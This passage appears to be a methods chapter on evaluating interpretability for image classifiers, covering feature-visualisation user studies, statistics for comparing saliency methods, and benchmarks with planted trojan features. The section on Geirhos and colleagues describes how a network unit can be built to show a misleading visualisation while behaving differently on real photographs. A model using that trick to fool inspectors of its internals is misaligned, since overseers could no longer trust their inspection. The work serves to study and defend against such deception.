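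A comparison across networks can easily favour one of them by accident. Researchers developed feature visualisation mostly on GoogLeNet, so the usual settings suit that network, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that these settings work poorly on others. One setting controls how much the nine synthesised images differ from one another. For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues searched for the highest value at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. They also ran the optimisation until it stopped making progress instead of fixing the number of steps.

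The study did not test synthesised images on the vision transformers. The available method for transformers added so much random noise at one step that it effectively searched at random, and without that step the images were unintelligible. The finding that photographs are more helpful therefore applies only to the convolutional networks tested.

### Less extreme photographs

A score of 80% may overstate how well people understand most units, because the task uses only the most extreme photographs. For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues ranked ImageNet's training images by activation, then took the strongly activating references from the top 180 and the test photographs from the next 20. They chose the weakly activating images in the same way from the bottom of the ranking. All the photographs a participant compares therefore come from the top or bottom 0.02% of the dataset.

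To test whether people understand the unit's behaviour more generally, they repeated the experiment with the same references but less extreme test photographs on two networks, a standard ResNet-50 and one trained on 400 million images. The last column of the table shows how far down the ranking the strongly activating test photographs were, calculated for 1.3 million training images.

| Difficulty | Percentile of the unit's activations | Photographs that activate the unit more |
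|---|---|---|
| Easy | Top of the ranking | Fewer than 200 |
| Medium | 99th | About 13,000 |
| Hard | 95th | About 65,000 |
| Very hard | 85th | About 195,000 |

Accuracy fell steeply between the easy and medium levels and kept falling as the photographs became less extreme. With synthesised references, people were already close to chance at the medium level. Their scores were fairly low even on the easy task, so the researchers did not test synthesised images at the harder levels. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 others do, so people who had learned what the unit responds to should have been able to recognise many such photographs.

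The units that people understood best on the easy task were not reliably the ones they understood best on the harder tasks. An experimenter who selects units using the easy task therefore cannot assume that people could also predict how those units respond to more typical photographs.

It might be unfair to show people the images that activate a unit most strongly and then test them on images that activate it less. Suppose a unit responds very strongly to dog faces and moderately to car wheels. The references would show only dogs, so participants could not be expected to choose a wheel at the 95th percentile of activation. Zimmermann and colleagues reason that two kinds of behaviour would appear as separate peaks in the distribution of activations. They found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, and conclude that the medium and hard photographs should reflect the same kind of behaviour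 as the easy ones.

This defence is weaker than it looks, because a smooth distribution can contain two kinds of behaviour. If the activations for dog faces and car wheels overlap enough, their combined distribution has no second peak. The harder task is still fair to the explanation method. If the unit also responds to wheels and the references show only dogs, the references describe the unit badly, and the score should reflect that. But the experimenter should not blame the participants for misreading the images. She could check whether the references are at fault by showing another group references from the same percentile as the test photographs. If accuracy recovered, the extreme images had left something out.

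Borowski and colleagues chose extreme photographs to estimate the best performance people could achieve, and warned that the benefit of synthesised images might not carry over to less extreme ones. Their 82% is therefore best read as an upper limit, and performance fell far below it in the later experiment.

### Visualisations that do not match the unit

Tests with people cannot distinguish a synthesised image that is hard to interpret from one that misrepresents the unit. Geirhos and colleagues showed that a synthesised image can misrepresent a unit by building a network in which one unit responds to feathers in photographs but its visualisation shows a donut.

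They combined an existing feather unit, an existing donut unit and a small added classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthesised image. The new unit in effect computes

ReLU(donut − k × E) + ReLU(feather − k × (1 − E))

where k is a very large number. On a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and the unit behaves like the feather unit. While someone synthesises a visualisation, E is 0, so the second term is zero and the process produces a donut. The added classifier was right 99.5% of the time. When Geirhos and colleagues altered every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

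They call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing how the unit behaves on relevant images. Their formal version describes the reverse problem, where two units have the same visualisation but behave differently. The altered unit is an example of both problems because it behaves like the feather unit but its visualisation looks like the donut unit's.

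A second manipulation needs no added classifier. Synthesised images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added a component that stays inactive up to the highest activation they observed on photographs and dominates the unit's response above it. This gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

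The two-image task would reveal both manipulations. A participant who saw the donut would choose a photograph of donuts, and the measured activation would show that she was wrong. Natural exemplars would still show feathers, because they are selected by how the unit responds to photographs. The test images need to be photographs, because people could get full marks on the altered network if the task asked them to match one synthesised image to another.

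Few networks will contain such a trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined ordinary ones. They reason that a good visualisation of "cat" should activate much the same units as photographs of cats. To set an upper limit on the similarity they could expect, they measured how similarly the network processes two photographs of the same class. They found that the network processes visualisations and photographs along largely different paths, and conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. They also prove that visualisations are guaranteed to be reliable only if one already knows a great deal about the network.

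Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion is too strong if it means that visualisations carry no information about natural images. Borowski and colleagues' participants could not have reached 82%, or even 72%, with images unrelated to the units. But different paths may explain why the visualisations stopped helping when the test photographs became less extreme. Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation a useful tool.

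### Naming a planted feature

All these tasks concern the unit's response to photographs the experimenter already has, which suits natural exemplars. Synthesised images might be more useful for finding a fault that no available photograph reveals. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for this purpose. They altered training labels so that a ResNet-50 learned to associate 12 visible features with unrelated classes. They then asked people to identify each feature from synthesised images.

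There were three kinds of features. The table shows how often each one made the network give the planted answer when it appeared in new photographs.

| Kind of feature | Features | Share of planted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small picture added to the photograph | Smiley face, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92 to 98% |
| Style of the whole image | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82 to 100% |
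| Everyday object in the scene | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31 to 43% |

For example, the network classified photographs containing a fork as "cicada". Half of the small pictures and half of the styles worked only in photographs of one class, which imitates faults that arise from an unusual combination of features. The green star, for instance, caused wallets to be classified as orangutans but had no such effect in photographs of other classes.

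Casper and colleagues compared seven existing methods and two of their own. Each method produced 100 images per feature, and 100 people saw the ten that scored best on the method's own objective. These people chose the feature from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together.

Two versions of ordinary feature visualisation create an image that maximises the output for the planted class. The version that draws the image with a small auxiliary network was among the most successful methods, while the version that builds it from wave patterns was among the least successful. How the image is constructed can therefore matter as much as what it is meant to maximise. Visualising ten units inside the network that contribute strongly to the class worked less well than visualising the class output.

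The other successful methods search for a small picture that changes the classifier's answer when added to a photograph. Two of them use an image generator to make the picture. The third, SNAFUE, searches about 265,000 natural image patches for those that the network represents most like synthesised patches. Its success shows that natural pictures can be useful too, provided a synthesised image guides the search.

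No single method reached 50% on average, and the combined set did best because different methods succeeded on different features. None of the methods generally helped people find the styles. Weak reliance on the styles cannot explain this, because they changed the network's answer far more often than the everyday objects did. People may have been unable to recognise the style in the synthesised images, or unable to pick it out of the eight options in any image. Showing another group real photographs in the elephant-skin style would help distinguish these explanations.

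Casper and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from a failure on their benchmark, which has only 12 features and eight options that may affect the results. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted ones, because networks tend to learn planted associations very strongly.

### Saliency maps and an edge detector

Casper and colleagues also used the planted pictures to test 16 attribution methods. Saliency maps need a photograph that contains the feature, so they used 100 photographs with the pictures added. For a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, they measured the correlation between each map and a mask of the picture's location. They scored an edge detector in the same way.

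Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The gradient, LIME and three other methods that alter the input beat it only slightly on average. As in other tests that compare a map with a full mask, a correct map of only part of the picture would lose points. Even so, a method that cannot beat an edge detector would be a poor guide to the location of the fault.

Casper and colleagues conclude from these results that synthesised images achieve more with less information. That comparison is indirect because they scored the saliency maps by correlation with a mask and the synthesised images by people's answers, and the two scores have no common scale. A person who saw a blurry saliency map over a photograph of a wallet with a green star might still pick "green star" from eight options. The study could have compared the methods directly by showing the maps to another group of participants,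 with a control group that saw only the photographs.

### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a contest on the same benchmark. The first challenge was to help people identify the 12 known features more often than the best earlier method, which had led to 49% correct answers. An entry called RFLA-Gen2, which improves on one of the methods that use an image generator, set a new record. Across the original study and the competition, several methods helped people find the small pictures and everyday objects, but the styles remained hard to identify.

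In the second challenge, contestants could use any method to name four secret objects that the organisers had linked to other classes. Naming the objects is harder than choosing them from a list. The table shows the contestants' guesses.

| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
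| TextCAVs | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Prototype Generation | Correct | Correct | Correct | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Correct | Basket | Correct | Correct |
| SNAFUE | Correct | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

The chair had the weakest effect on the network, changing its answer to "salmon" in 18% of cases, yet four of the five entries found it. The potted plant had the strongest effect, changing the answer in 40% of cases, but three entries found it. How often a planted feature changes the network's answer is therefore a poor guide to how hard the feature is to discover.

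Both entries that named all four objects used an unaltered network for comparison. TextCAVs produces words instead of images. It measures how sensitive a class is to thousands of concepts and lists the ones that the altered network is more sensitive to than the unaltered one. RFLA-Gen2 also looks for differences between the two networks' predictions. An engineer investigating an unexplained fault may not have a fault-free version of the network, so these results may overstate how well the methods would work in practice.

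Some of the wrong guesses may also describe the network correctly. Boxing gloves often appear with punching bags, and a barrel looks like a drum, so the network may well have learned both associations from ordinary photographs. Prototype Generation reports that when only the output for a class was maximised, stronger, legitimate features like these tended to hide the planted one. FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 avoid this by penalising images that resemble the class. The benchmark therefore rewards methods for finding what is unusual about a class, and a faithful picture of everything the network associates with the class could get a low score.

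### Replacing the participants

Tests with people become expensive when a network has thousands of units. The Zimmermann study of nine networks estimates that testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. An automated judge would make such tests routine if its answers matched people's.

In 2023, Casper and colleagues gave the synthesised images and the same eight options to CLIP, a model that measures how well images match other images or descriptions. CLIP identified the planted features less well and less consistently than people did. They also used one model to caption sets of ten natural patches and ChatGPT to summarise the captions. The summaries worked for sets that showed cats or children, but when the common property was a colour or a pattern, they mostly named the objects instead. Both experiments used models that are now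 several years old, so the results are weak evidence about what current models could do.

Zimmermann and colleagues released their data so that others could develop better judges. The data include the images people saw and over 130,000 responses, 76,000 of which passed the quality checks. The researchers expected people to do better on units that respond at one clear location in an image and on units that respond to few images, but neither property reliably predicted people's scores.

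Most of these responses come from the easy task. A judge that matched them could still fail on less extreme photographs, where people's scores change a lot and the order of the units also changes, so developers should check a judge separately at each level of difficulty. They should also test it without the explanation, as with language models that stand in for participants. With no reference images, it should score close to 50%, as people did in the first experiment.

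## Testing whether a task separates the methods

A task can be free of obvious bias and still fail to distinguish good explanation methods from bad ones. Every method may score close to the maximum, or the differences may be so small that another set of photographs would reverse them. A task separates the methods only if the differences between their scores are larger than the noise and recur when someone repeats the experiment.

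An experimenter can check five things in order: whether the methods beat baselines that ignore the classifier, such as an edge detector; whether their scores have room to differ; whether the differences exceed the variation across images and training runs; whether the ranking holds when the experiment is repeated; and whether the score measures what she claims it does. This order saves work because the experiment is not worth repeating if every method loses to a baseline.

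### Beating a map made without the classifier

Gevaert and colleagues first test which methods do better than a random baseline. They score each method and the baseline on the same 256 correctly classified images from each dataset, then apply a paired t-test, which uses the difference between the two scores on each image.

Pairing matters because some images are much easier than others. Suppose a method beats the baseline by 0.02 on average, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across images. If we score the two on separate sets of 256 images, the standard error of the difference is 0.3 × √(2/256) = 0.027, which is larger than the difference itself. If we score both on the same 256 images and the per-image differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.1/√256 = 0.006, and the method is ahead by about three standard errors.

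An edge detector can be a much stronger baseline than a random map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They compared an edge detector with four attribution methods: the gradient, input times gradient, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the score backwards layer by layer. When they deleted the highest-rated pixels first, either input times gradient or SHAP did best, depending on the replacement colour. They also deleted the lowest-rated pixels first, which should barely change the output if the map is good. On this test, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, while SHAP and input times gradient did worse than random deletion.

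The edge detector gives its lowest values to large areas of even colour, such as sky, and replacing these with the average colour removes little that the classifier needs. If an edge detector can get the best score on a task, the task measures something unrelated to the classifier, so its ranking of the real explanation methods is also suspect.

Comparing explanation methods only with one another does not show whether any of them beats an edge detector. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), for example, ranked 17 methods with 20 scores in a benchmark called LATEC, but did not assess how faithful any single method was in absolute terms.

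### Room for a difference

The more accurate people already are without maps, the less room there is for methods to differ in how much they help. In the prediction tasks of Colin and colleagues, utility is accuracy with maps divided by accuracy without them, so it can be at most 100% divided by the accuracy without maps.

| Task | Accuracy without maps | Highest possible utility | Best utility observed | Share of the headroom used |
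|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf or husky | 61.6% | 1.62 | 1.34 | 54% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 1.33 | 1.13 | 40% |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 1.67 | 1.00 | Under 1% |

The fox task left the most room for improvement of the three, so a ceiling effect cannot explain why no method helped there. The leaf task left the least, which makes its results look weaker than they are. The best gain in utility was 0.13 on the leaf task and 0.34 on the wolf task, but the two are closer as shares of the possible improvement, at 40% and 54%.

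The arithmetic gives only an upper limit on the headroom, because a perfect score may be impossible, for example if the classifier's errors on foxes follow no rule that people can learn. An experimenter can estimate the headroom better by giving another group the best help she can devise, such as a written description of the classifier's rule, and treating their score as the practical maximum. Im and colleagues used their "oracle" maps in a similar way.

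Automatic scores can also run out of headroom, as the pointing game did when Nishankar and colleagues used it on ResNet-50.

### Images that are too easy or too hard

Even when the average score is middling, most of the images may be unable to separate the methods. If every method succeeds on half of the images and fails on another third, the methods can differ only on the remaining sixth.

In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) tested 11 very different image classifiers, including a vision transformer and a highly compressed network, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. For 46.0% of the photographs, at most one network was wrong, and for another 11.5%, at most one was right. Only the remaining 42.5% could reveal much about how the networks differed.

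They used Cohen's kappa to measure whether networks made errors on the same photographs. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When they varied the design and training of a network one factor at a time, kappa stayed around 0.7. When they removed the trivial and impossible photographs, which made up most of the test set, kappa fell close to zero for many pairs of networks. Those photographs had hidden differences in what the networks had learned.

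These results are about classifiers, so applying them to explanation methods is an inference. It is plausible because nearly every map will peak on a dog that fills the photograph, and perhaps none will peak on a bird that covers only a few pixels. If only 42.5% of the images can distinguish two methods, the experimenter needs about 2.4 times (1/0.425) as many images as if all of them could.

Tomsett and colleagues report a related effect with a network that classified 59% of the test images with a confidence above 0.99. SHAP and input times gradient mark some pixels as evidence against the predicted class. Deleting those pixels should raise the confidence, but on these images it had almost no room to rise. When the lowest-rated pixels were deleted first, both methods did worse than random on the full set but better than random on the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 0.8.

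An experimenter should not use the scores of the methods she is comparing to choose the informative images. If she keeps the images on which those methods disagree, she also keeps those on which one method scored better by chance. She can instead judge difficulty from a pilot study, other methods or a simple property such as the object's size, and then collect new scores. She should inspect the impossible images before removing them, because the marked region may be wrong, or the methods may all fail in a way that users need to know about. A claim about ordinary use still requires the full set, including the easy images.

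### How many trials a difference needs

Even with plenty of headroom, a small experiment can miss a real difference. Suppose the true accuracies in two conditions are p₁ and p₂. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level, the experimenter needs about this many independent trials per condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Telling 60% from 68% takes 7.84 × 0.458 / 0.0064, or about 560 trials per condition. Telling 66% from 68% takes 7.84 × 0.442 / 0.0004, or about 8,700, which is roughly 16 times as many for a quarter of the difference.

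These accuracies come from the 2021 occlusion study by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which participants scored 60% without reference images, 68% with synthesised images (the abstract's figure) and 66% with the weakest alternative. Each condition had 50 participants with 18 main trials each, or 900 trials. If the trials were independent, that would be enough to detect the benefit of having references, which requires 560 trials per condition, or about 740 using the results section's figure of 67% for synthesised images. But it is only about a tenth of the number needed to distinguish synthesised images from the weakest alternative. With 900 independent trials per condition, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about six points. The study is therefore good evidence against a large advantage for synthesised images, but it cannot rule out a small one.

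The trials were not independent, which makes the real requirement higher. A person who misunderstands the task will tend to get many of her 18 trials wrong, so her answers contain less information than 18 answers from different people. If each person contributes m trials and ρ is the correlation between two trials from the same person, the required number of trials grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

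With m = 18 and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.85. The 900 trials are then worth about 490 independent ones, which is less than the 560 needed to tell 60% from 68%. With a correlation of 0.1, the 900 trials are worth about 330.

Answers also cluster by image and by unit. Each condition used ten sets of 18 trials, with five people per set, so its 900 answers cover only 180 different trials, spread over 18 units. More participants would make the estimates for those units more precise but would not show how people perform on the network's other units. Using the same images in every condition helps because a difficult image then lowers the scores in all of them, and much of its effect cancels in the comparison.

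### What a significant overall test proves

Researchers often begin with one test of all their groups together. Colin and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which compares the spread of the group averages with the spread of individual scores within each group. The ratio of the two, F, is close to 1 on average if the groups do not really differ. Their test included all eight groups in the table below, which gives each group's average accuracy over the three test sessions.

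| Maps shown with the examples | Wolf or husky | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% |
| Control map | 58.6% | 76.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% |
| Input times gradient | 65.7% | 79.6% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% |

On the leaf task, the eight groups did not all perform alike (F = 4.29, p < 0.001). But this result could occur even if all six methods helped equally, because the groups with no map and with the control map would still score lower. The pairwise tests against the group without maps also don't show whether the six methods differ from one another.

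The published figures allow a rough test of the six methods alone. It assumes 30 people per group and uses the reported F to estimate how much individual scores varied. On the leaf task, F for the six methods is about 1.2, well below the roughly 2.25 needed for significance. The maps helped people on this task, but there is no good evidence that some helped more than others. On the wolf task, F is about 6, so that task separated the methods.

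It did not establish a full ranking, though. By the same estimate, the difference between two groups on the wolf task has a standard error of about 3.7 points. Grad-CAM's lead of 7.5 points over occlusion is about two standard errors, which would be significant if this were the only comparison. But six methods form 15 pairs, and a standard correction for testing them all requires a lead of about 2.9 standard errors. Grad-CAM has a lead that large over the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients, but not over occlusion or SmoothGrad.

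### Variation between training runs

Two networks with the same design and training data can rely on different features if they start training from different random weights. Testing many images on only one network does not reveal this variation.

Suppose Grad-CAM beats integrated gradients by six points on one network, tested on 500 images, with a standard error of one point. The experimenter retrains the network from four other starting points and finds differences of 1, −2, 5 and 0 points. The average over the five networks is two points, with a standard error of 1.5. With so few networks, the average would have to exceed about 4.2 points to be significant, so the comparison that looked decisive on one network is inconclusive across all five.

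The original six points may still be correct for the first network, which is enough if she only wants to explain that one. To make a claim about networks of this kind, she would need to test several, and adding images cannot make up for testing too few. Tomsett and colleagues, for example, used one trained network and describe their results as an illustration of what can go wrong rather than a general finding.

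### Comparing two rankings

If a task separates the methods, a repetition should put them in a similar order. Kendall's tau measures the similarity of two rankings by looking at every pair of methods. A pair is concordant if the same method is ahead in both rankings and discordant if the order reverses. Then

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs)

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones, and around 0 for unrelated ones.

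The six methods in the table form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. Grad-CAM and input times gradient are a concordant pair, because Grad-CAM is ahead on both the wolves and the leaves. Grad-CAM and the gradient are discordant, because Grad-CAM leads by 17 points on the wolves but trails by two on the leaves. Six pairs are concordant, eight are discordant, and one counts as neither, because Grad-CAM and occlusion tie on the leaves. Tau is (6 − 8)/15 = −0.13, so the ranking on one task is almost no use for predicting the ranking on the other.

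This value is very imprecise. The gradient and input times gradient are only 0.07 points apart on the wolf task, and swapping their ranks would change tau to zero. With six methods and no ties, at least 14 of the 15 pairs must be concordant for a two-sided test to be significant at the 5% level. Tau may be low because the best method depends on the task, or because both rankings are mostly noise.

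Comparing repeated tests within one task helps distinguish these causes. In the data from Colin and colleagues, tau between the first and last test sessions is 0.73 for the wolves, 0.40 for the leaves and −0.47 for the foxes. The wolf ranking was fairly stable, so noise alone is a poor explanation for why it didn't match the leaf ranking. The fox ranking largely reversed, which could easily happen if no method helped. The same people took both sessions, which probably makes the rankings look more stable than they would with new participants.

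### Agreement between images

A ranking can also change from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measured this by treating each image as a judge who ranks the methods. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between judges:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than random ones. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The table shows the results Tomsett and colleagues got by replacing pixels with the average colour. The deletion scores are based on removing 100 pixels, and the single-pixel score is the correlation between each pixel's importance in the map and the change in output when only that pixel changes.

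| Score | Four attribution methods | With the edge detector added |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, highest-rated pixels first | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Deletion, lowest-rated pixels first | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.18 |

None of the values comes close to 0.65. With random replacement colours, the highest was 0.28. Adding the edge detector raised the agreement because its position was more predictable than those of the real methods. The overall test has a similar problem, because an easily recognised baseline makes the whole comparison look more conclusive.

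Low agreement between images does not mean that the average ranking is unreliable. If k images are drawn from the same collection, the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing estimates the reliability of their average ranking as

kα / [1 + (k − 1)α]

For deletion with random colours, α = 0.13, so ten images give a reliability of 0.60 and 256 images give 0.97. A researcher could therefore be fairly sure which method does best on average over the 256 images and still have little idea which map to trust for a particular photograph. Tomsett and colleagues are mainly concerned with individual photographs, because a person who relies on an explanation is usually looking at only one.

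Fresz and colleagues later used two of the reliability tests to assess scores for saliency maps (2024). *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes changing how the classifier is trained to make the rankings more consistent. This may produce a better test, but the ranking then applies to the modified classifier, so the experimenter has to check separately that it holds for the classifier she wants to explain.

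### New datasets and networks

Studies disagree about how well rankings of explanation methods carry over to other images. Gevaert and colleagues advise comparing the methods again for each use, whereas Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually changed little between datasets or network designs, as long as the type of data stayed the same. Klein and colleagues tested the methods on three image collections (ImageNet, retinal scans and satellite photographs) with two convolutional networks and a transformer.

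The choice of datasets may explain much of this disagreement. Gevaert and colleagues included images ranging from 28 × 28 to 224 × 224 pixels and used a much smaller network for the smallest ones. Klein and colleagues limit their claim to data whose size and character are "not too distinct". A ranking from ImageNet may therefore be a reasonable first guess for satellite photographs, but a ranking from handwritten digits is not.

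Klein and colleagues also found exceptions among the networks. The ranks of Grad-CAM and its relatives varied more across networks than those of other methods, and LRP's ranks differed between convolutional networks and transformers. The 2026 results of Nishankar and colleagues fit this pattern, since Grad-CAM's scores fell sharply on EfficientViT, which LATEC did not include. Klein and colleagues found that methods based on a transformer's attention weights gave relatively stable maps when the input changed slightly. Nishankar and colleagues found the same for attention rollout, which combines these weights across layers, but its maps were poor at locating the object.

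### Stable scores that measure the wrong thing

A score cannot be valid if its results are mostly noise, but a consistent score can still measure something other than what its name suggests. LATEC's three complexity measures, which are supposed to indicate whether a map is concise and understandable, agreed almost perfectly on the ranking of methods. Yet they rated Grad-CAM's smooth maps as more complex than the scattered dots of integrated gradients. Klein and colleagues explain that all three measures treat each pixel separately, so they favour maps with a few isolated bright pixels over maps with one connected region. Using more images or training runs would have produced the same questionable ranking.

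Measures of faithfulness have the opposite problem, which is that they often disagree. LATEC includes eleven of them, and on images, occlusion ranked second of 17 methods on one and sixteenth on another. Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks that different measures gave a method varied less than random ranks would. For occlusion, input times gradient and two other methods, the ranks varied less in only about 27% of cases, and the test would give that result in 10% of cases by chance. Tomsett and colleagues likewise found correlations of at most 0.34 between the single-pixel score and deletion of the highest-rated pixels.

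Klein and colleagues respond by averaging a method's ranks over many measures and reporting how much the ranks vary. The average depends less on the choice of a single measure, but it has no clear meaning if the measures assess different properties. It also depends on how many measures of each kind the benchmark includes, so five variants of deletion would count five times as much as one measure of something else. An experimenter with a specific question would do better to choose the measure that matches the question and use the others to find out where the conclusion changes.

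*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice of a reliable score as a research problem in its own right and offers a tool for it, MetaQuantus. An experimenter can also test a score directly on a classifier with a planted feature. She scores a map that highlights the feature, the same map shifted to one side, and a map that highlights an equally conspicuous but irrelevant object. If the first map does not score clearly better than the other two, the score cannot support a claim about faithfulness, however consistent its rankings are.

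### A checklist

1. **Baselines:** Score random maps, an edge detector and, for tests with people, a group without explanations. Continue only with methods that beat them.
2. **Headroom:** Calculate the highest possible score and estimate the highest achievable one. Change the task if the baseline is already close to it.
3. **Informative images:** Find out how many images every method gets right or wrong. Select for difficulty using separate data.
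4. **Sample size:** Decide the smallest difference that matters and calculate the number of trials before starting. Allow for repeated answers from the same person and about the same image.
5. **Direct comparisons:** Test the methods against one another, without the baselines, and correct for the number of pairs.
6. **Training runs:** Repeat the comparison on several trained networks if the claim covers more than one.
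7. **Recurrence:** Compare the rankings on new images and, if the claim extends that far, on other datasets and network designs. Report tau along with the number of methods.
8. **Validity:** Confirm that the score prefers a map known to be correct over one known to be wrong.
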